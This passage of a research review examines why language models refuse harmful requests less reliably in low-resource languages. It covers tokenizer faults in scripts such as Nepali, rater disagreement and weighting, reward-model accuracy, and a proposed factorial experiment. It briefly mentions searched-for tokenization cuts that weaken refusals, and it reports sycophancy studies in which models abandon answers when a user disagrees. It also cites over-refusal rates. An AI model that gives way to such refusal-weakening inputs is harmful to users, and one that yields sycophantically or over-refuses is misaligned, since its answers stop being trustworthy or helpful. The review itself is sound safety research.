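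This proves that an effect exists, but not how much of any natural gap it explains. The harmful cuts came from a deliberate search for cuts that weaken refusals, and they don't occur in ordinary use. Most small changes have little effect. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, splitting one token of a sentence made the model's prediction of a fixed continuation worse by a median of only 0.11 nats, and 39% of the splits improved it. That test measured prediction, not refusal, but it suggests that the harmful cuts are far from typical.

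The altered tokenization in this experiment was new to the models, whereas a model that normally receives Nepali in small pieces has seen those pieces throughout its training. That familiarity might make the pieces less harmful when the model is used, but they could already have made Nepali harder to learn. A test that only changes how requests are tokenized can't measure that effect on learning.

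### A fault that looks like a shortage of data

Regmi and colleagues tried to repair a Nepali tokenizer with more text, which shows how easily a tokenizer fault can be mistaken for data scarcity. A tokenizer usually divides text into words before it starts merging, and no merge can cross a word boundary. Many tokenizers inherit a rule from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters.

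The rule works for English. But in Nepali and many other languages of South and Southeast Asia, writers attach most vowels to consonants as signs. Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters, classes these signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts a word at every vowel sign. The word *nepālī* ("Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, so it ends up in six pieces. A rule that accepts marks as part of a word leaves it whole.

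Merges can't rejoin the pieces, so the number of pieces per word sets a minimum for fertility. For Nepali, the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 under the corrected one, however much text the developer adds. To confirm this, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in the rule and varied the share of Nepali in the training text. The table gives tokens per Nepali word.

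| Share of Nepali | Letters only | Letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.84 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 4.76 | 1.47 |

Raising the share of Nepali barely changes the 4.84 in the first row, so the small share is not the cause, though a developer who saw only that number would probably blame it. More Nepali does help once the rule is corrected, and scarcity can still be a problem. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer accepts marks but uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of text in Devanagari, the script of Nepali and Hindi.

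In a comparison of 26 languages, the letters-only rule affected all 17 that write vowels this way. It produced 1.5 times as many pieces as the corrected rule in Tibetan and 9 times as many in Thai, but made no difference in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. Modern Arabic prose looks almost unaffected because it omits most vowel marks, but a sample with the marks written out, as in scripture, broke into 6.5 times as many pieces.

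The fault is widespread. Of 1,345 of the most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 63.3% used a letters-only rule. Many of these models may never be used in an affected language, so this figure measures exposure rather than harm. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, use the corrected rule.

To test whether the fault makes a model worse, the team trained three small models on English and Nepali. The first used the faulty tokenizer and the second used the corrected one, and each trained on 4 billion tokens. On unseen Nepali text, the first scored 0.4080 bits per byte and the second 0.3899, an improvement of 4.4%. The third model used the faulty tokenizer but trained on 6.36 billion tokens, enough to cover the same text as the second. It scored 0.3925.

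About six-sevenths of the difference therefore disappeared once the model with the faulty tokenizer had read the same text, although the longer training also took 59% more computation. The remaining difference is too small to trust because the team trained each model only once. Most of the harm seems to have come from fitting less text into the training budget, which left the model short of text even though more was available. A decomposition could count this loss as an effect of tokenization if it measured the text the developer had collected, or of scarce text if it measured the text the model had read.

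The fault doesn't always produce a large safety gap. Llama-3's tokenizer has the letters-only rule, which affects Thai most. But in the test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests less often in Thai than in Japanese, which the rule doesn't affect. With a corrected tokenizer, the model might have complied even less often in Thai.

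## How much do safety examples and the people who label them contribute?

Many languages with little text and high tokenizer fertility also have few safety examples and raters. A shortage of examples or raters could produce the same safety gap as scarce text or high fertility. People often blame the gap on poor annotator coverage, which can mean four things, each with a different effect on the model.

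### Four meanings of annotator coverage

A reward model learns its scores from pairs of answers, each with a record of which answer a rater preferred. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. If d is the score of a refusal minus the score of a harmful answer to the same request, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the refusal is:

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If raters prefer the refusal 90% of the time, the best-fitting d is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If they split evenly, d is 0, and refusing does not raise the language model's score.

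**Too few safety examples in the language.** Without any Hausa pairs, the reward model relies on what it learned in other languages, and d could take almost any value in Hausa. The language model's refusal boundary, the level of apparent harm at which it refuses, stays where the English examples put it. That may be too high for a language in which the model's harm signal is weak. The number of examples is a crude measure of this shortage, though. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 quality-filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

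**Having too few raters** mostly adds noise to the labels. Suppose 70% of Hausa speakers would call an answer unsafe. A single rater will give the minority's label 30% of the time, a majority of three raters 22% of the time and a majority of five 16%. Over thousands of examples, mistakes in one direction partly offset mistakes in the other. The noise shrinks the differences between the reward model's scores, but the model usually still ranks the answers correctly.

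If half the labels come from raters who don't speak the language or dialect and guess at random, a 90% preference for the refusal turns into 70%, and d falls from 2.2 to 0.85. In practice, these raters' errors are probably systematic. They may flag harmless words that look alarming and miss insults they have never heard, which would raise both over-refusal and harmful compliance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which annotators' bias against African American English carried over into hate-speech detectors.

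**Raters may not share the affected group's view of harm.** Their labels can still look excellent, because they understand the text and agree with one another. But if 70% of the affected group would prefer a refusal and only 36% of the raters do, d is −0.58 instead of 0.85. The reward model then scores the harmful answer above the refusal, and more labels from the same raters only make the error more consistent. The refusal boundary moves on topics where the groups disagree, but may be fine elsewhere.

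### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to allow such comparisons. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For 350 of these, they recruited 123 American raters, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They removed 19 for careless work, and the remaining 104 each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. Another 173 raters, in the United States and India, supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 other conversations.

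In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

A striking example doesn't show how much groups differ in general. Homan and colleagues therefore analysed both samples together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, using a multilevel model. It splits each rating into parts:

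rating = overall average + rater's strictness + conversation's severity + remainder

Suppose the average rating is 40 on a 100-point scale of harm. If a rater who typically scores 15 points above average judges a conversation that typically scores 20 points above average, the model predicts 75 (40 + 15 + 20). If the rater gives it 90, the remainder is 15. The model accounts for a strict rater being strict throughout, so it doesn't treat one person's 350 ratings as 350 independent opinions, as an ordinary regression would. It estimates separate variances for the rater, the conversation and the remainder, which add up to the total variation in the ratings.

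Homan and colleagues' published estimates imply that differences between conversations accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings and differences between raters for 28%, while neither accounted for the remaining 40%. Ratings therefore depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation.

To find out how much of the raters' share belongs to groups, researchers divide strictness again:

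rater's strictness = group's average strictness + individual's departure from it

The DICES analysis doesn't show how much of the variation was due to demographics. Its figure of 28% covers race, gender, age and education, but also the phase of data collection, which had the largest effects. The third phase deliberately included more harmful conversations. Race made no clear difference by itself, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Some of the most dramatic results concern Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them.

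### Small average differences, large disagreements

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) provide a cleaner estimate in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their countries, and found eight. In these datasets, more than 9,000 people gave about 350,000 ratings of material including chatbot conversations, generated images and hate speech. The researchers sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, then fitted multilevel models with and without group information.

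Adding age, gender and (where available) ethnicity to the model reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%, while adding cultural zone instead reduced it by 5.08%. Each addition significantly improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets. Cultural zone also improved predictions when the model already included demographics, so it adds information beyond them.

So about 95% of the variation in strictness was between people in the same group. If group differences also made up 5% of the variation in strictness across all of DICES, they would account for only about 1.4% of the total variation in its ratings (5% of the 28% due to strictness).

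These models can understate how much groups matter, because they give each group a single shift that applies to every item. Suppose group B calls half of the items unsafe 20 percentage points more often than group A does, and the other half 20 points less often. The groups are equally strict on average, so group membership explains none of the variance between raters, and the groups' disagreement about every item ends up in the remainder. Homan and colleagues describe a model in which the effect of race could vary between conversations, but the models they report don't include this variation.

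Saakyan and colleagues looked for such items separately and estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are culturally sensitive, meaning that people with a particular set of cultural values find them unsafe but a rating process that ignores culture would probably label them safe. For deciding what a model should refuse, this 10% matters more than the 5%.

None of the datasets balanced its raters by both culture and demographics, and in one, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. In another, people rated only their own conversations with a chatbot, so the severity of a conversation can't be separated from the rater's reaction to it. DICES is good evidence about different views of harm, but it is entirely in English, so it can't show how much labels get worse when raters don't understand Hausa.

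Replacing people with language models introduces a different source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance in automatic judges' ratings in a similar way, using 141 answers from four commercial models to prompts from a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' differing reactions to particular items added 16.7%. About 94% of the test's items were clearly safe, which leaves little variation between items and makes the judges' share look larger. Even so, relying on one automatic judge is much like relying on one human rater.

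### Reweighting the raters

If a pool of raters doesn't match a model's users, the obvious correction is to give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose groups A and B each make up half the users, but the pool has 100 raters from A and ten from B, and the two groups disagree as the White and Black raters did about the lynching conversation.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
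| Raters | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Raters who say "unsafe" | 36 | 7 | 43 (39%) |
| Weight per rater | 0.55 | 5.5 | |
| Weighted "unsafe" votes | 19.8 | 38.5 | 58.3 (53%) |

By simple majority, the same ratings produce the label "safe" without weighting and "unsafe" with it. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because ten people now carry half the total weight. The 53% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, so the label for this one conversation could easily be wrong. Over many conversations, weighting would still move the labels in the right direction on average, provided that the ten raters resemble the rest of group B.

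Without the ten raters from group B, weighting can't correct the result, because there are no group B ratings to weight. If x% of group B would say "unsafe", the corrected figure is 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × x, which can be anything from 18% to 68%. The right label is "unsafe" if x is above 64, but we can't tell whether it is from the 100 raters in group A. The same problem arises when nobody in the pool speaks a given language. Both are forms of the positivity problem in causal decomposition.

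Saakyan and colleagues compared language models with real raters from different cultures and found the models unreliable substitutes, although they could help to pick out items that need human raters. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) takes a related approach to the problem of missing raters, in which three models judge prompts that come with demographic descriptions. This shows how the models respond to the descriptions, not what the people described would say.

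Even in a representative pool, the majority can also outvote a minority. If group B makes up only 10% of users, correctly weighted votes are 39% "unsafe", and the conversation is still labelled "safe" even though 70% of group B, the group it concerns most, disagrees. Whether that group's view should prevail is an ethical choice, like choosing which differences are allowable in a health comparison.

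### Are reward models guessing in low-resource languages?

The studies of raters do not show whether reward models work in languages with few ratings. In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lucas and colleagues base much of their case for a pretraining bottleneck on the 49–50% accuracy of these models in low-resource languages. They cite two studies for this figure, but only one contains it.

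The 49–50% figure that Lucas and colleagues cite comes from an experiment in which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on machine-translated conversations. Their reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. With an extra training technique, the figures were 65.9% and 49.9%. The range therefore covers two versions of one small reward model, averaged over a handful of languages. Shen and colleagues used only a 7-billion-parameter model, so their experiment doesn't show that accuracy is at chance "regardless of model scale", as Lucas and colleagues write. Lucas and colleagues concede in their position paper that the figure comes mainly from this one study and needs independent replication.

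The other cited paper, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), tested about 25 reward models in 23 languages. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language the paper lists. On safety questions, the ten best models scored about 6 points lower on average outside English, which is a real gap, but they were still far more accurate than guessing. These findings don't refute the Llama 2 result, however, because the 23 languages include none of the five low-resource languages in that experiment.

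Some reward models may do worse than chance at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. *Relic* (2025) reports that open reward models scored unsafe answers higher than safe ones in Bodo, a low-resource language of India. Training on those scores would push a model towards harmful answers.

A shortage of preference examples can't fully explain the 49.4% accuracy, because Shen and colleagues translated the same examples into every language. Bad translation could lower accuracy, since even a perfect reward model can only guess between two answers that are equally incomprehensible. If the model would be right 63.3% of the time on clear pairs and translation had ruined half the pairs, accuracy would be 0.5 × 63.3 + 0.5 × 50, or about 57%. For accuracy to fall to 50%, translation would have to ruin nearly every pair in the test.

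That seems unlikely. In the same study, GPT-4 gave relevant replies to 65–76% of harmful requests that the same program had translated into Hausa, Igbo, Kamba and Urdu, so much of the meaning evidently survived. But besides any damage to the test, poor translations in the training pairs could have prevented the reward model from learning in these languages. Llama 2's weak grasp of the languages probably contributed too, and the experiment doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Gureja and colleagues found that a better translation program raised reward models' accuracy by 1 to 3 points, though they tested languages that machines already translate fairly well.

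Disagreements between human labellers are also hard to interpret. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between answers, the speakers initially agreed with the original English preferences only 80% of the time in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 87% in Indonesian. In most disagreements, the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as errors, conferred with the speakers and updated the labels, after which agreement rose to 94–98%. Some probably were errors, but others may have been honest differences about what counts as harm, and correcting them all doesn't separate the two.

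Lucas and colleagues write that their hypothesis would be refuted if, for example, a reward model trained only on high-resource data did equally well in the low-resource languages of M-RewardBench. But if the model did worse in those languages, a lack of preference examples in them would explain the gap just as well as a lack of pretraining text.

Lucas and colleagues also ran an experiment on dialects of English, which avoids differences in script and most problems of translation. Twenty guard models classified harmful content with 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% on average across 50 other dialects. After fine-tuning on labelled dialect examples, the 15.7-point gap shrank to 0.2 points or less. For six dialects, the rate at which the models missed harmful content remained about 6 points higher, which Lucas and colleagues present as support for the pretraining explanation.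 It seems more natural to emphasise that labelled examples removed almost the whole average gap with no change to pretraining. This doesn't prove that missing examples caused the gap, and guard models classify text instead of answering requests, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that later training can achieve little.

### Changing the raters and training again

Surveys show that raters disagree, and tests of reward models show that scores vary by language. Testing whether the choice of raters changes a finished model's behaviour requires changing the raters and retraining the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

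The participants rated 1,761 prompt-answer pairs about gender-related subjects, in English or in German translation. An open model without safety training had written the answers, so many were objectionable. Each participant judged five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

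The team then fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used a method that learns directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. They used the same number of ratings from each group, so no group's model could do better just because it had more data.

| Ratings used for training | Outcome | Difference in improvement |
|---|---|---|
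| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 3.4 points |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |

So the choice of raters can change a model. These differences are modest, and whether they count as improvements depends on whose idea of toxicity or emotional awareness the final test uses. Chance may also have contributed, because each participant saw only five pairs, so the groups' ratings didn't cover the same answers equally. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. On toxicity, their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

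The team's method of handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect than their choice of raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's label, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a choice between two options. A developer who recruits a diverse pool of raters could therefore lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

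Ali and colleagues did not measure refusals or compare safety between languages, and English and German are both high-resource languages. Their experiment shows that the choice of raters can affect a model, but not how much of the safety gap between English and Hausa it explains. Measuring that would require two groups of raters, such as fluent Hausa speakers and people working from machine translations, to label the same Hausa answers. Researchers would then train otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels and measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in both languages. They would also need to compare fluent speakers with different views of harm, because fluent raters can still misjudge what endangers the model's users.

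## What experiment would separate the causes?

Retraining a model on different raters' labels would show what the raters contribute, and the same approach works for other causes. Researchers could train small models that differ only in how much text in a language they are trained on, how well the tokenizer handles that language and whether their safety examples include it. No published study appears to have done this and measured refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) measured refusals of requests partly translated into Spanish or Chinese. It treats uneven exposure to languages as one hypothesis and notes that testing it would take controlled comparisons of language coverage in pretraining and safety training.

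### Eight combinations

A factorial experiment would test all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of a low and a high setting for each of the three factors. Changing one factor at a time would take only four kinds of model, but it wouldn't show whether text helps more once a model has safety examples. The amounts below are suggestions.

| Factor | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the target language | As much content as 100 megabytes of English | As much content as 5 gigabytes of English |
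| Tokenizer | Built from text that leaves the language out | Built from text that includes it |
| Safety examples | 10,000, all in English | 10,000, of which 2,000 are in the target language |

The target language must have plenty of text, as Indonesian does, to make the high-text setting possible. The researchers create the low-text setting by withholding most of that text. Both settings need the same mixture of sources, because otherwise the domain would change along with the amount of text.

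Comparing a tokenizer trained with the target language to one trained without it is safer than comparing tokenizers with more or less vocabulary for that language. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made prediction worse in all 31 languages studied, but models also predicted Tamil less well when it had the largest share of that text.

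The experiment uses the same two tokenizers with both amounts of text. A language with more text normally also gets a better tokenizer, so the experiment has to vary the two independently to tell their effects apart.

Every model gets the same number of safety examples, so that a benefit from more safety training isn't mistaken for a benefit from training in the language. Native speakers should check the translated examples. Annotator coverage could be a fourth factor, but adding it would double the number of combinations to 16.

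Each combination needs several random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. Three seeds per combination give 24 models. These require only 12 pretraining runs, because safety training comes last and researchers can copy each pretrained model and give the two copies different safety training. A well-funded university group can afford this, since the tokenizer study trained 123 models, most with 1.27 billion parameters.

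### What to hold fixed

When a model learns more than one language, "the same amount of training" can mean the same amount in one language or the same amount in total. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with bilingual ones in both ways. In the first comparison, both models had 1,500 steps of English, so the bilingual model trained for twice as long overall. In the second, both trained for 3,000 steps in total, so the bilingual model saw half as much English.

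Training longer to accommodate more target-language text could improve the model in general, while cutting English text to make room could lower English refusals and shrink the gap without improving safety in the target language. A third language can serve as filler instead. Every model is trained on the same English text, and text in an unrelated language fills whatever part of the token budget the target language doesn't use, so total tokens and computation stay the same in all eight combinations. The filler might help or hinder the target language a little, so it should come from a different family and use a different script.

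The filler also offsets the extra tokens that a poor tokenizer uses for the target text. This keeps the content the model reads equal, but it excludes the harm that comes from fitting less text into a fixed budget, which caused most of the damage in the Nepali experiment by Regmi and colleagues. A developer who wants to measure a tokenizer's full practical effect would also have to run a comparison that includes this harm.

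Training on each document only once in all eight combinations avoids the added complication of repeating scarce text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that 36 passes through a small collection worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. Repetition also affected the Tamil result, where the harm from the changed tokenizer was about half as large when the model read every document only once.

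### What to measure

Researchers should sort responses to harmful and matched harmless requests, in both English and the target language, into the categories described earlier. They also need a language with a safety gap whose causes they can separate. *Schützen* (2026) tested 15 models in Bulgarian and German. Safety was expected to be weaker in Bulgarian, but every model gave safe answers more than 95% of the time.

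Measuring whether a model recognises harm would help show how each factor works, but the harmless requests used for comparison have to resemble the harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated the kind of test that had found a clear harm signal in low-resource languages, but with harmless requests worded like harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC fell by 0.003 in English and by 0.276 in low-resource languages. Checks on the translations made bad translation an unlikely cause. The finding considerably weakens the case that these models recognise harm and merely fail to act on it. If the factorial experiment used only harmless requests that were easy to tell from harmful ones, it might miss the ability that more text improves.

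### An invented result

Suppose the experiment gives the following invented refusal rates for harmful requests. The model refuses 90% of those in English in every combination, so the gap starts at 45 points.

| What is at its high setting | Refusal in the target language |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 45% |
| Text | 55% |
| Tokenizer | 47% |
| Safety examples | 60% |
| Text and tokenizer | 62% |
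| Text and safety examples | 80% |
| Tokenizer and safety examples | 66% |
| All three | 88% |

More text adds 10 points if it is the first change (45% to 55%) and 22 if it is the last (66% to 88%). It adds 15 points after the tokenizer change alone and 20 after the safety-example change alone. A plausible reason is that a model trained on little text processes safety examples poorly and so learns little from them.

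The three changes can happen in six orders. Text comes first in two of them and last in two. In the remaining two it comes second, once after the tokenizer and once after the safety examples. Its Shapley share is the average over all six:

text = (10 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 22 + 22) / 6 = 16.5 points

The other shares follow in the same way:

tokenizer = (2 + 2 + 7 + 6 + 8 + 8) / 6 = 5.5 points

safety examples = (15 + 15 + 25 + 19 + 26 + 26) / 6 = 21 points

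Together they account for 43 of the 45 points. The remaining 2 points come from something the experiment didn't change, such as mistranslated test requests.

Calculating from the interactions gives the same shares. Separately, the three changes add 10, 2 and 15 points, or 27 in total, so the other 16 of the 43 points appear only when changes are combined. Text and safety examples add 10 points more together than they do separately, text and tokenizer add 5 more, and tokenizer and safety examples add 4 more. These extras total 19, which is 3 more than 16, so the interaction of all three is −3. Text gets its own 10 points, half of each two-factor interaction that involves it and a third of the three-factor interaction, which gives 10 + 2.5 + 5 − 1 = 16.5.

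Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, points out that the two calculations agree for any number of factors. Climate scientists have a similar problem, because each combination of factors requires another simulation. Jansma ran a simple climate model 16,384 times to cover every combination of 14 factors, and found that 23% of the cumulative warming beyond 2°C came from interactions between them. Randomly sampling some of the orders in which factors can be added requires fewer runs. Seven candidate causes of a safety gap have 128 combinations, but ten random orders would need at most 62 of them. With only three factors, sampling saves almost nothing.

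Random variation between seeds also limits how precisely the experiment can divide the gap among causes. Suppose refusal rates typically vary by 3 points between seeds. With three seeds per combination, a 2-point gain from changing the tokenizer first would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 18 seeds per combination. The tokenizer's Shapley share would have a margin of roughly 3 points, because it uses all 24 models. The experiment could therefore show that the tokenizer matters on average without showing that changing it first would help.

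### Which number does a planner need?

There are three correct ways to measure how much of the gap is due to scarce text. Adding text alone closes 10 points, or 22% of the gap. The Shapley share is 16.5 points, or 37%. Leaving text out of an otherwise complete repair would lose 22 points of improvement, or 49% of the gap.

The Shapley share suits a planner who has to divide credit or responsibility for the whole 43 points, for instance in a report on how three shortages jointly produced the gap. It is a poor forecast of what any one purchase will achieve. Text has a Shapley share of 16.5 points, but a developer at the baseline who buys only text will gain 10.

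A planner deciding what to buy next needs to know how much each change would improve the model in its present state. At the baseline, adding safety examples gives the largest gain of any single change, at 15 points. Once the model has them, adding text gains 20 points and changing the tokenizer gains 6. The planner should then weigh these gains against each change's cost and its effect on over-refusal, which needs its own table.

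A better tokenizer adds 2 points when it is the first change made, but 8 points (80% to 88%) when the model also has more text and safety examples. For a developer about to build a new model with those additions, the 8-point gain is the relevant one, and the decision matters before pretraining because a tokenizer is expensive to replace afterward.

If scarce text also caused the poor tokenizer, relieving the scarcity would improve the tokenizer too. Together, these changes would add 17 points at the baseline and 28 in a model that already has safety examples. The size of the effect attributed to scarcity therefore depends on whether it includes the consequences of scarcity, such as the poor tokenizer.

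### Starving a language of text

A cheaper experiment would train one model on plenty of Indonesian text and another on very little. This would isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the script, the test requests and the native speakers who check the answers would be the same for both.

Researchers have used this design to study capability. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) limited the text in better-supplied languages to the amount available for low-resource ones, in a mixture that was 97.5% English. This allowed comparison with results from more text and the use of established tests. The study also included experiments in Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Igbo. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) varied both the amount of text and how the tokenizer split words during training, but some of its models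 with less text also trained for half as many steps, so a direct comparison would mix the effects of text volume and training length. Neither study measured safety.

Indonesian with its training data deliberately reduced still differs from a language that is scarce on the web. A random sample of Indonesian pages covers many subjects, while the text available in such a language may be mostly scripture. Researchers could imitate this by restricting the sample to religious sites, but they would then be testing the effect of data quality as well as volume.

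### Adding text to an existing model

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more text in the target language, instead of training a new one from scratch. The results are easier to interpret if the researchers know what was in the model's original training data. For this reason, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) used OLMo 2, whose developers fully documented its training data.

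Some studies of this kind do measure safety, with mixed results. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 250,000 documents in each of seven languages, including Amharic and Burmese, and added 10,000 new tokens per language to the models' vocabularies. They used no safety examples in those languages. The adapted models did better than the originals, on average, on two translated tests of whether a model assigns higher probability to benign sentences than to hateful ones. But two of the adaptation methods lowered scores on a truthfulness test, by 11 and 14 points.

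These tests don't measure refusals, and the text and the vocabulary changed together. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained versions on the new text with the old vocabulary. Comparing refusals in both sets of models would separate the vocabulary's effect from the text's.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, examined Thai and Nordic models that other developers had built from Llama 3 8B. Neither developer had documented any safety measures. After trying to provoke harmful answers from these and other national models, Chae and colleagues concluded that such projects often neglect even basic safety standards. Training on more text in a language may improve a model's grasp of it but weaken the refusals it learned earlier. A simple before-and-after comparison would show only the net effect.

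Further training can weaken refusals even in languages absent from the new training data. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), training on harmless English, Korean and Chinese examples lowered refusals in Swahili by 9.3 points, though another set of harmless examples produced no detectable fall. A continued-pretraining experiment therefore needs a control model trained on the same amount of extra text in English. A better design would start from a model without safety training, train one copy on text in the language being tested and another on English text, and then give both the same safety training. Merging the adapted model with the original is a less reliable solution. *BYOL* (2026) reports that merging helps preserve English-style behaviour on bias and toxicity, but describes it as unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

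### Changing only the safety examples

Safety examples are the easiest of the three factors to change, and the best experiments that measure safety focus on them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) took versions of Llama whose refusals had been removed and retrained them on different sets of languages. A balanced set gave the lowest rates of harmful compliance in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Among single-language sets, English worked best, and closely related languages such as Polish and Czech gave similar results. However, the original models had already had safety training, and traces of it may have made the retraining easier.

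*IndoSafety* (2025) comes closer to combining regional text with safety examples. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of requests in one Indonesian test, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o. That gap could reflect many differences between the developers. But when the researchers gave Sailor2 safety examples in formal Indonesian, its unsafe answers fell substantially, and they also fell in Javanese and Sundanese, so regional text alone had evidently not been enough.

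Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same multilingual safety data to Apertus-8B before and after its developers' own instruction training. Harmful compliance on their HarmBench test ended at 1.5% and 1.4%, so the starting point made little difference to the final rate. In Olmo-3-7B, the first stage of the new training cut harmful compliance from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4%. A factorial experiment that counted only refusals of harmful requests would show a large gain from the safety examples but not the rise in over-refusal. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the examples' language, because the untreated models had none of the new safety data in any language.

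### Swapping the tokenizer

Researchers could isolate the tokenizer's effect by giving the same safety training to existing models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as those in *TokSuite*. The models from *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* are also public and cover more languages. They include models whose tokenizers were built from English only, from 6 or 21 languages, or from all 31.

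Training copies of these models with and without safety examples in Tamil would cover four of the eight combinations without new pretraining. Comparing the results would show whether a better tokenizer makes the examples more effective, but only for the amount of Tamil text already used in pretraining.

### Following a model through training

Developers of open models sometimes publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each checkpoint a moral question with an answer already filled in, followed by either a user's disagreement or a neutral remark, and measured how much more often the model changed the answer after the disagreement.

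In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the rate of changed answers by 24 points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Within 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced instruction-like data, the effect had grown to 59 points. In Apertus 8B, the main rise came later, from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. The stage at which a behaviour appears in one model therefore poorly predicts when it will appear in another. Averages also hid shifts in which answers a model changed under disagreement, so a safety study should keep the result for each request.

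The experiment covered only English. Apertus would suit a multilingual version, since *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open family of models trained in many languages. Models rarely refuse requests before safety training, so researchers would have to fine-tune several pretraining checkpoints on the same safety examples and then compare their refusals.

Applying safety training to successive checkpoints of one model would show how its effect grows as the model is trained on more text. It wouldn't isolate the effect of text in one language, because a later checkpoint has usually been trained on more text in every language. It also couldn't test the effect of the tokenizer, which stays the same throughout.

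### Would the results hold in larger models?

Experiments on small models often correctly predict how training data will affect larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters across many choices of training text. Their prediction errors were highly correlated, although the correlation's strength depended on the test and the size of the small model. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text. On several standard tests, experiments with 0.01% of the computation used for a billion-parameter model could predict more than 80% of the time which of two collections would be better for that model.

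Those predictions worked best with the probabilities a model assigned to answers, which change more smoothly than the share of correct answers. A safety experiment could likewise compare the probability of a refusal with that of a harmful answer. It should use the total probability of each text, because a per-token average would change with the tokenizer.

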